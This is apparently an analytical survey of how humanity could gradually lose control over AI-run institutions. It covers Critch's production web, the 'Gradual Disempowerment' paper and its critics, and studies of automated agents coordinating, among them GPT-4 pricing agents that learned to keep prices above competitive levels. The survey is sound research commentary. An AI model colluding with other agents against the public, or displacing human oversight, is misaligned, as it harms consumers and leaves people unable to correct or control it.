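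Today's firms depend on people at every point, and governments can regulate or dissolve them. In 1911, the United States Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, then one of the most powerful companies in the world. The company, which had no production web to protect it from the government, complied.

Critch could reply that the break-up changed who sold the oil but not how much people burned. But governments have changed whole processes too. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and trade restrictions made it costly for a country to stay outside. This was easier than restraining automation would be, because few companies made the chemicals and those companies could sell substitutes.

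Alexander thought automated firms might escape regulation altogether. He imagined a ride-sharing program that paid for its own computing power in digital currency, so the police would have nobody to arrest except its programmer, the drivers and the passengers. But heavy fines for a few drivers could persuade many of the rest to stop.

The DAO, one of the experiments that inspired him, also turned out to depend on people. It was an investment fund that ran on software and had no managers. In June 2016, less than three weeks after Alexander's post, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and diverted about a third of its money. People could overrule the program only if enough of them agreed to run different software. The following month, most users of Ethereum, the network it ran on, did so, which reversed the theft. A minority refused and kept the old record going as a separate currency.

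All these examples come from a time when firms and governments needed human workers. They show that people can control powerful organisations now. In Critch's story, companies become uncontrollable only after they stop needing people, so the examples are better evidence that people could interrupt the early stages than that they could reverse the last stage.

### Would obedient AI prevent it?

Christiano replied that he did not understand why the companies in Critch's story would end up working against their shareholders if each company's AI really did what its shareholders wanted. Shareholders want to keep breathing, so an automated chief executive that saw oxygen running out would presumably warn the board and seek an agreement with other companies. He suspected that Critch had tacitly assumed AI systems that did not do what their owners wanted.

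Critch answered that obedience is a matter of degree. A board that meets its AI chief executive every week loses business to rivals that don't wait for meetings, so it tells the AI to consult less often. The AI warns that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board might wish the others would slow down. The AI has followed its instructions, but the company has still moved away from what its owners would choose if they had time to consider each decision.

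The effect of competition depends on how much business a company loses by consulting people. Suppose one company reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while another gives up a tenth of that growth to look after people and grows by 9%. After 50 years, the second company is still 63% as large as the first. Christiano thought that preserving human values would require only a small sacrifice, and in this example the more humane company survives comfortably. But if contracts go to whoever answers within a second, a company that waits a day for a human decision may lose nearly all of them. Critch expected the disadvantage to matter most early in the race, when careless companies could gain ground quickly.

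AI could also help with the agreements. If each insurer's AI could inspect the other's records and prove that its review was still running, the two firms could sign a contract that kept them both at 10. Critch agreed that better bargaining was the way out, but doubted that it would come in time without much more research. Competition law already forbids some agreements between rivals, and for good reason. Companies that learn to coordinate can also raise prices together, as Axelrod pointed out in his exchange with Hillis. An agreement that frees companies from a trap helps everyone else only if the public has some say in its terms.

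### Hidden responsibility

Some critics think stories about runaway systems let the people behind those systems escape blame. In 2017, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technologists find this believable because their own companies already pursue growth and ignore the damage. He wrote that when they try to imagine superintelligence, they come up with unrestrained capitalism.

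Heffernan (2024), in *Orga is not Mecha*, makes a similar charge in psychological terms. She regards the fear of autonomous machines as an unconscious defence, in which an imaginary danger takes the place of the AI industry's responsibility for harming society and the environment, which the industry cannot acknowledge.

A fear can serve this purpose and still be well founded, so explaining why people hold it doesn't settle whether it is true. The charge also fits Land, who presented capitalism as the agent of history and people as its material, better than it fits Hillis or Runciman. Hillis compared corporations to AI for the opposite purpose, asking why people worry about hypothetical machines when they could be working out how to control the corporations they already have. Runciman warned that treating states and corporations as if they were simply us risks "letting them off the hook" for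 choices they make on our behalf.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues object to talk of agents for a more practical reason. They class large AI models with markets and bureaucracies, as ways of organising what people know, and say that people imagine them all as characters because such things are hard to think about. Developers now build these models into AI agents that carry out long tasks, so the contrast between a model and an agent has become less useful. The paper's historical point does not depend on that contrast. Libel law, deposit insurance and financial regulators limited the harm done by earlier technologies, but only after people had campaigned for them for many years.

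The example of the two insurers helps to assign responsibility. A firm that drops its review because its rival did can fairly say it had little choice, unless it also lobbies against the penalty that would have let both firms keep their reviews. The Staffordshire potters, by contrast, asked for a law.

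## Gradual disempowerment, 2025–2026

In Andrew Critch's production web, companies escape human control first and governments lose track of them later. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together, and that each loss would speed up the others. People and institutions would replace human work with cheaper or better machine work, one task at a time, until hardly anything depended on people. This could happen without a sudden leap in what AI can do or an AI system that seeks power.

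### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, cultures and governments mostly produce outcomes people want. They call this "alignment", a word AI researchers usually apply to AI systems. They do not think it is complete or automatic.

Institutions are kept aligned with human interests in two ways. People exercise explicit control when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Implicit alignment arises because institutions need people, as a state needs taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than votes, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it.

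If AI takes over the work, institutions no longer need people. Explicit control weakens too, because a strike has little effect when nobody needs the workers. AI systems could also be better than people at doing the harmful things that institutions already reward, such as selling products that make customers ill. Because the economy, culture and the state influence one another, harm in one could spread to the others. People might end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues would count that as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

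Much depends on whether explicit control can survive once human labour is no longer needed. The example of pensioners suggests that it sometimes can. Most of them do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who pay for their pensions and expect to grow old themselves, so they are weaker evidence for what would happen in a country where almost nobody works.

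### Richer workers with a smaller share

Kulveit and colleagues cite data from 2024 and earlier showing that consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output in the United States and pay for labour about 60%. The two figures shouldn't be added, because one measures spending on output and the other measures income from it. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that people's wants drive most demand and their work provides most supply. The 70% only loosely measures what people choose to buy, because it includes medical care that insurers and the government pay for. Kulveit and colleagues also say that labour's share has been stable for over a century, but the data set they cite, the Penn World Table, starts in 1950.

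Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do the harder tasks too, so displaced workers might have no other work to move to. Competition would push firms to adopt it, and so would payroll taxes and minimum wage laws, which apply to a clerk but not to software. Expectations could speed up the change. If students expect software to do all translation, fewer of them will train as translators, and firms that would have hired a translator will have to buy the software.

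Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. Wages rise from 60 to 100, so workers can buy two-thirds more than before. But income from capital, which here includes machines, software, buildings and land, rises from 40 to 900. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Workers are richer, but they now receive only a tenth of all income, so businesses have much less reason to make what workers want.

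Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Suppose workers earn 60 and spend 30 on housing, food and energy. Their wage later rises to 100, but data centres now compete for the land and electricity needed to provide these basics. The basics become four times as expensive while other prices stay the same, so they cost 120, more than the entire wage.

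Rising wages would not show that workers were safe. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before machines can do everything. While many tasks still need people, better machines make human work more valuable. Once only a few such tasks remain, so many people compete to do them that wages fall.

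Some economists doubt that change on this scale is near. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, because firms could profitably automate only about 5% of the work in the economy. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the 5% figure may be too low. But his method is a useful check on scenarios that assume firms will automate any work AI can do.

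### Who owns the machines

The example so far leaves out who receives the 900. Suppose the economy consists of 100 households that earn equal wages.

| Who receives the income from capital | Ordinary household's income before | Ordinary household's income after | Who controls the 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households equally | 1.0 | 10.0 | Everyone |
| One household | 0.6 | 1.0 | One household |
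| The state, which pays out half of it equally | 0.8 | 5.5 | The government |
| Companies that reinvest it all and answer to no human owner | 0.6 | 1.0 | Nobody |

Labour's share of income falls to 10% in every case, but an ordinary household may become ten times richer or only two-thirds richer. That household earns the same 1.0 in wages whether one family owns all the capital or nobody does. Humanity as a whole loses control of the 900 in capital income only if the companies are accountable to no one.

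*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, uses this distinction to object that the economic argument shows only that power becomes concentrated, not that everyone loses it. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they earn wages, anyone can run more copies of them, so competition could push their pay down to the cost of computing power, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition may force owners to let AI manage their investments without supervision, but it doesn't force them to give up ownership.

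This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. It gives the other 99 households little reassurance, although a government can at least tax a human owner.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) argues that people could lose control of a competitive AI economy even if they owned all of it at the start. One of its examples, as Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. If the economy grows by 20% a year while a family's investments, which miss the newest companies, grow by 10%, then after ten years the family is 2.6 times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen to 42% of what it was. The aristocracy's decline supports the claim that owners can lose ground in this relative sense, but it does not show that wealth would pass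 from people to machines, because the aristocrats lost ground to other people and many of them stayed rich.

Ownership also depends on somebody enforcing it. *Dos Capital*, by thezvi, reprints a dispute in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on legal property rights against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. He has in mind an AI strong enough to ignore the law, which the argument for gradual disempowerment is not supposed to need. But even under an ordinary government, people who live on dividends are more exposed than people who live on wages. If the state confiscates their shares, they may have nothing else to live on, whereas a worker who loses their savings can earn more.

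### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, habits and stories that compete to spread. Some help the people who adopt them, and others spread despite doing harm. Until now they have all needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems came to write, select and pass on most of what circulates, an ideology hostile to human life could survive without human believers.

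Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the text entered the training data of later models. People could then get similar behaviour from another company's model with a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small, and that companies now usually adjust their models to prevent it.

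People could lose cultural influence while producing more culture than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still decide what to watch and buy as long as they had the money. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were doing well. The weakness of this reply is that culture also shapes what people want and whom they admire, so their choices are not an independent check on culture.

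*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper, takes that point much further. "Memetic capture" means AI gradually displaces people from producing, selecting, passing on and arguing about culture, until culture no longer serves them and they can no longer recognise what has happened. AI would make more of the content, decide who sees it, and replace some of the friends, teachers and therapists people talk to when working out what they value. Sahoo concludes that culture is the most dangerous of the three areas, because people notice when they lose a job but not when their preferences change.

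The paper asserts much of this without showing it. If people cannot recognise capture, their contentment is not evidence against it, and the thesis becomes almost as hard to refute as Butler's 1863 claim that refusing to destroy the machines would prove our servitude. Sahoo calls Sydney a small case of memetic capture, but people recognised it immediately and companies suppressed it. The paper cites works from 2014 for the claim that recommendation algorithms have changed election results. Later evidence is mixed at best. Researchers who altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users for three months around the 2020 US election found little effect on the users' political attitudes.

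Sahoo also proposes an index of human influence over culture. One of its four parts divides the variety of AI-made culture by the variety of human-made culture, using Shannon entropy, a standard measure that rises by one each time the number of equally common types doubles. If people in a country write equally in 16 languages and AI systems in four, the entropies are 4 and 2, and the score is 0.5. If 12 of the human languages then die out, the score rises to a perfect 1. Sahoo admits that regulators would have to recalibrate the measure if this happened. The paper does not calculate the index for any country. Its formal proofs mostly restate its own rules, such as a proof that a new type of AI application does no cultural harm during a review period when nobody may deploy it.

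### A state that does not need its citizens

Modern states need their citizens' taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this helped make states more responsive to citizens. If AI companies paid most of the tax, a government would have less reason to educate its people or listen to them. The nearest existing cases are "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a change in the source of government revenue.

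States also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Automated forces would not refuse unless someone had designed them to, and AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it grew. If AI systems also drafted most legislation and advised politicians on what existing law meant, elections might continue while fewer and fewer people understood what they were voting on.

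*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how the people at the top could lose power this way. It argues that only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, that they would get ample warning if their AI systems were truthful, and that so small a group should be able to reach an agreement. Its guess is that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do what they should, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't do what they should.

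One answer is that a title can outlast the power that went with it. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. But English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was beheaded in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. The example shows that formal authority can become empty, but it is weak evidence that this would happen quietly.

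### When one loss leads to another

Governments regulate markets, and public opinion restrains both, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. For example, the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence legislation and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. When the state in the table pays out half the income from capital, each household gets more than four-fifths of its income from the government. That solves the problem of lost wages, but it makes citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

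The tobacco case also shows the connections working the other way. Medical research, taxes and smoking bans reduced the share of American adults who smoke from about 42% in 1965 to less than 12% in 2022. Many smokers died during those decades, but the industry did not become too powerful to restrain.

Whether losses of human influence grow without limit depends on how strongly each one causes the next. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and every point lost causes a further loss of k points elsewhere. The total loss is 10 + 10k + 10k² + …, which equals 10/(1 − k) if k is less than 1. That is 20 points if k is 0.5 and 50 if k is 0.8. If k is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence is left. Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible links between the economy, culture and the state but do not estimate how strong they are. If people respond to a loss by organising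 and winning some influence back, k could be small or even negative.

Gradual disempowerment meets two of the four conditions, since it is unintended and is coordinated by markets, laws and customs. The extreme version would meet a third, because people would be subordinate to a system they could not survive outside. The case for the fourth, that the system has a goal, is weaker. Firms and states already seek profit and power, and if one of them held back on automation, competition could restore the pace. But most of the argument is about people losing control, which can happen without anything else gaining it.

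### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) had already described a gradual route to catastrophe. It contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a very powerful AI causes one overwhelming event, with "accumulative" ones. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

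An electricity grid shows how this can work. Suppose three power stations can each supply 100 megawatts and are each supplying 60. If one fails, the other two must supply 90 each, and the lights stay on. Now suppose demand has slowly risen until each station supplies 70. If one fails, the other two would need to supply 105 each, so they shut down too. The gradual increase does no visible damage by itself, but it leaves the grid unable to cope with the loss of one station.

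Kasirzadeh applies the idea to an imagined 2040. In it, AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch nearly everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. This is a thought experiment, so the 40% is an assumption, not a forecast. She also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, which makes it hard to tell a society close to collapse from one in temporary difficulty.

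Her catastrophe would be easy to recognise once it arrived, because things would stop working. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe a future in which crime might fall, public services improve and output grow while people lose control, so someone watching only for breakdowns would miss the loss of control.

### Jedlička on the missing opposition

In August 2026, Jedlička criticised both accounts for leaving out much of what sociologists and historians know about how societies respond to technology. His main complaint is that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that corrects it. People in these scenarios lose their work, privacy and influence, and hardly anyone organises to stop it.

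Jedlička thinks the omission comes partly from the theory behind the scenarios. Describing society as a set of interacting systems makes it easy to trace how a failure spreads, but tends to hide conflict between groups. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. He expects AI to create opposing camps. People whose jobs depend on AI companies would defend the industry, while people who had lost work or independence might form a movement against it.

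People's responses also depend on what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that, similarly, whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than whether the public blames AI for them.

He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. Small decisions can fix the course of a technology for generations, as when Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846. The United States, China and the European Union have different laws and institutions, so AI may spread at different speeds and with different results in each. This is a serious problem for Kulveit and colleagues, who describe the loss of influence as global and permanent. They could reply that competition between countries would put the cautious ones at a disadvantage, but they would have to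 show that the disadvantage was large.

Some people may also become attached to AI companions and defend them. Others may resent systems that tell them what to do, as people often do when they feel someone is taking away a freedom.

These arguments lead to what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by people expecting a technological singularity, when AI progress would transform everything. If enough people believe that AI is about to take over, they may force governments to restrict it, which would prevent the takeover they predicted. The social upheaval could come before the technology people fear, or instead of it.

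Part of the criticism is too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries on the way to collapse, and Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene. They also explain that later resistance might fail because AI would strengthen the police and the army. The charge of technological determinism fits them only loosely, because competition between firms and between states drives their scenario.

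His historical cases are also better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. The British government sent thousands of troops against the machine-breakers and made frame-breaking punishable by death. The Hollywood writers won limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios still needed writers. If the argument about implicit alignment is right, strikes will become less effective as AI improves, so the timing of resistance matters as much as whether it happens.

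Jedlička lists mechanisms but does not offer a model that could predict which of them will prevail. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest interrupts them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves this time because they have done so before. Neither Kulveit nor Kasirzadeh appears to have published a reply yet.

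### Remedies and their costs

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Some of their proposals would have governments limit AI directly by requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people and the industries that employ them. The group regards these limits mainly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind.

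Other proposals would give people more influence by making democratic procedures faster and more representative, by making laws and scientific results understandable without AI, and by providing AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. A delegate might help a tenant negotiate with a landlord's software, for example. But if everyone relied on delegates from a few companies, those companies would gain a new kind of power.

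In the long run, Kulveit and colleagues want research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human ends. So far the term describes a problem more than a method for solving it.

Sahoo proposes citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, that could set binding rules for AI in culture and would review each new type of application before its release. Sahoo says the assemblies must be free to allow changes that the index counts as a loss, since people might embrace them. This respects people's choices, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that captured people cannot judge their own situation.

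*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. If an AI system served people's interests and was more competent than they were, refusing its help could be a serious mistake. It also suggests waiting, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. Waiting is reasonable if the change is reversible, but the argument about strikes and taxes implies that people would lose the means of responding as fast as they learned about the danger, which would make waiting risky.

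### Measuring human influence

Waiting is safer if people can tell how much influence they have already lost. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, even if only for military AI. It suggests that researchers could then track the same systems over time and detect a loss of influence before the worst effects appear.

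Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how much popular culture people still create. For politics, they propose tracking how complex legislation is and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes.

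Labour's share of income is the easiest of these figures to obtain but hard to interpret. On the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers most private business, it fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016 and about 54% in late 2025. Most of the decline came before firms could use modern AI, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies, among other causes. The figure also does not measure who owns the capital, as the table of 100 households shows.

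Surveys of how many firms use AI reveal even less about control. A bakery that drafts emails with a chatbot and a bank that lets software approve loans may both report using AI. A better survey would ask which decisions take effect without a person's approval, how much money they involve, and whether anyone could reverse them the next day.

A person's approval can be a formality. If a manager accepts 99% of the software's recommendations, the software may be excellent, or the manager may have stopped reading the recommendations. Sahoo would count oversight as meaningful only if people overrode the software often enough, but a minimum rate could force them to reject good advice. A firm could learn more by secretly adding 100 bad recommendations and counting how many the manager catches.

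The best direct measurements so far concern individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for any that could lead users to believe false things about the world, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk was distortion of a user's picture of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some other conversations, users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, including one who wrote that "it wasn't me".

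Among a separate set of user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. People may have come to trust AI more, or different kinds of users may have started leaving ratings. When the paper appeared, its first two authors worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two others had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. Several of them therefore had a stake in the results, though their interests differed.

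The study does not measure influence over the economy or the state. A person could use AI wisely every day and still have no say in how companies invest. The study's definition also does not count someone as disempowered if she forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS, whereas the wider argument is partly about what happens when people lose skills that institutions used to need. The study did find that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, so an AI company that competed by training its models only to please users could make the problem worse.

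## What automated agents have done together, 2010–2026

Critch's production web needs many automated systems to coordinate without a person arranging it. Since 2010, real incidents and experiments have tested whether they can. Such coordination is little evidence that the systems govern people, however, because two programs can work together perfectly and still stop as soon as their owners switch them off.

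### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff at two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the episode in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2.32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next.

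High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon began passing them to one another. In the worst 14 seconds, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the report's figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Few contracts were reaching anyone who wanted to keep them, even though the volume made the market look busy. By 2.45 the futures had fallen 5.1%, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained.

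In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of every trade over four days and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When prices were about to fall, their computers sold to the last buyers at the old price before slower traders could. People may have played a larger part in the crash than regulators first thought. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

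Nobody intended the crash, but the programs were coordinated in the sense that each adjusted to what the others did. The crash was not directed at a goal, because feedback amplified the fall in prices without steering them to any particular level. The recovery was closer to the way prices return to Smith's natural price, since bargain hunters brought most prices back to where they had been. Nobody had to keep serving the market against their own interests. The exchange's software halted futures trading for five seconds, prices then steadied, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades. No person could have acted within those seconds, so human control depended on a rule people had written beforehand.

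### Software that keeps prices high

In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. This was amplifying feedback, as in the flash crash. The higher price reached $23.7 million before somebody noticed and reset it.

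In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello found a less conspicuous and more durable kind of coordination between two learning programs that set prices in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of the estimated profit from each price, given the prices both had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and then updated the table. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

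They nevertheless learned to charge more than competing firms would. Their extra profit averaged about 85% in the main experiment, on a scale where 0% is ordinary competition and 100% is a shared monopoly. For example, if each firm would earn 10 under competition and 20 under monopoly, 85% means earning about 18.5. With four firms, the figure was still 56%.

The economists then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices stayed low for a few rounds before climbing back to their old level. The forced cut was usually unprofitable. The pair's return to the same outcome after the disturbance is good evidence of goal-directedness in the limited sense. The programs had learned a milder version of the strategy that could keep two insurers from dropping their reviews.

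The programs needed about 850,000 rounds of practice, which would take 97 years if shops changed prices once an hour. A company could train its software in a simulation first, but its real rivals might not behave like the simulated ones.

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2020) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Stations with local competitors raised their margins by about 9% after adopting it, while stations without competitors did not. Where there were only two stations, margins stayed the same if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. The rise began about a year after adoption, which fits the idea that the programs needed time to learn.

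The economists could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Learning is only one possible explanation. Another is that a station has little reason to cut prices if its neighbour's software matches every cut within minutes.

Language models may not need long practice to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices, using past prices and their own earlier notes. Within 300 rounds, pairs of agents settled on prices above the competitive level. The prompts did not mention collusion, but their wording made a large difference. Prices were higher when the prompt warned against actions that undermine profit than when it mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales.

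Pricing software can therefore meet the first three conditions, although its goal concerns only a price. Subordination is weak because the station owners profit from the software and could change it at any time, though drivers pay more for petrol and may have little choice in a town with two stations. The law is a greater obstacle to correcting the result, because competition law mostly forbids agreements between firms, and it is hard to prove an agreement between programs that never exchanged a message.

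### Conventions without a leader

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models could agree on something that had no value apart from the agreement. They made groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same model. In each game, two agents chosen at random each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five games and was not told that it belonged to a group.

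With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter. The winning letter varied between runs, although some letters won more often than others.

The preference for certain letters partly arose during the game. Agents based on Llama 3.1 showed no detectable preference between Q and M in their first game, picking M 50.8% of the time. After a match they almost always kept their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. By the third game they were choosing M about 56% of the time, and later games reinforced the difference. This happened because the model reacted differently to mixed records when the letters were swapped. After two failed games, agents with one such record chose M 85% of the time, but agents with the swapped record chose Q only 45% of the time.

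Ashery and colleagues conclude that testing agents one at a time can miss a group's bias, which is true of tests that look only at the first move. But the experimenters found the uneven reactions by giving single agents different records. The group's bias is therefore emergent in the weak sense that someone who tested one agent thoroughly enough could have predicted which letter the group would favour.

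The researchers also added agents that always chose the losing letter. In experiments with people, such a minority has had to be about 25% of the group to change everyone else's convention. Among the agents, the necessary share ranged from 2%, or one in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have learned about this well-known game from their training data and could be reproducing its usual result instead of discovering a convention. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that the bias differs between models and that recognising a game does not stop a model from following the prompt. The variety of winning letters supports the reply, because a model could learn from its training data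 that such games end in agreement without learning which letter 24 copies will agree on. Familiarity with the game could still have helped them agree faster, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how systems with no such training would behave.

These groups meet the first two conditions, and their conventions survive small disturbances, which is a weak form of goal-directedness. They contain no people, so they cannot subordinate anyone.

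### More than the sum of the agents

Another difficulty is that copies of one model can behave alike without coordinating, just as people all put up umbrellas when it rains. To show that a group does more than its members do separately, an experimenter has to find something in their joint behaviour that is missing from their individual records.

Christoph Riedl proposed such a test in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). Each agent guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk to one another and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent lowers its guess after hearing "too high", the total may end up too low. A group does better when it divides the work, with some agents changing their guesses while others keep theirs.

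Riedl measured how well the agents' past guesses predicted what came next, and how much of that prediction depended on looking at several agents together. Two agents whose guesses always add up to 10, for example, are connected in a way that neither agent's guesses show alone. In the basic version of the experiment, the agents influenced one another over time but showed little useful division of labour. Giving each agent a different personality made their roles more distinct. The agents complemented one another in working towards the target only when the prompt also told them to think about what the others might do.

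These agents coordinated best when someone told them to consider the group. They worked out their own roles, but a person had given them the idea of doing so.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and seemed to provide a test outside the laboratory. Agents on the site appeared to found a religion, "Crustafarianism", invent a secret language and issue manifestos against humanity. Newspapers around the world reported on them within days.

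Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how much of the agents' activity people had directed. The agents' software normally wakes them on a regular schedule, every four hours or more, but a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li divided the typical variation in the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which suggests that they ran by themselves, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human prompting.

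None of the six most famous themes began with a clearly autonomous account. The phrase "my human" came from the site's suggestions for posts. Manifestos against humanity fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after a security breach closed the site for 44 hours and agents had to log in again. The crowd was also smaller than it looked, since four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments Li analysed, nearly all on one day. When two of them commented on the same post, the second typically followed within 12 seconds.

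The percentages are rough, because a person can schedule posts regularly and a program can run irregularly. Li uses the closure to check the method but says both that accounts steered by people came back first and that scheduled agents did, because they needed no reconfiguration. The origins of the famous themes are better evidence than the overall percentages.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site for eight months and collected over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. As in human crowds, a few posts attracted most of the attention, and a ten-hour-old post received new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. But a discussion ten times as large received only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. Human-like crowd patterns are weak evidence of social life,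 because a feed that puts popular posts at the top can produce some of them whoever is reading.

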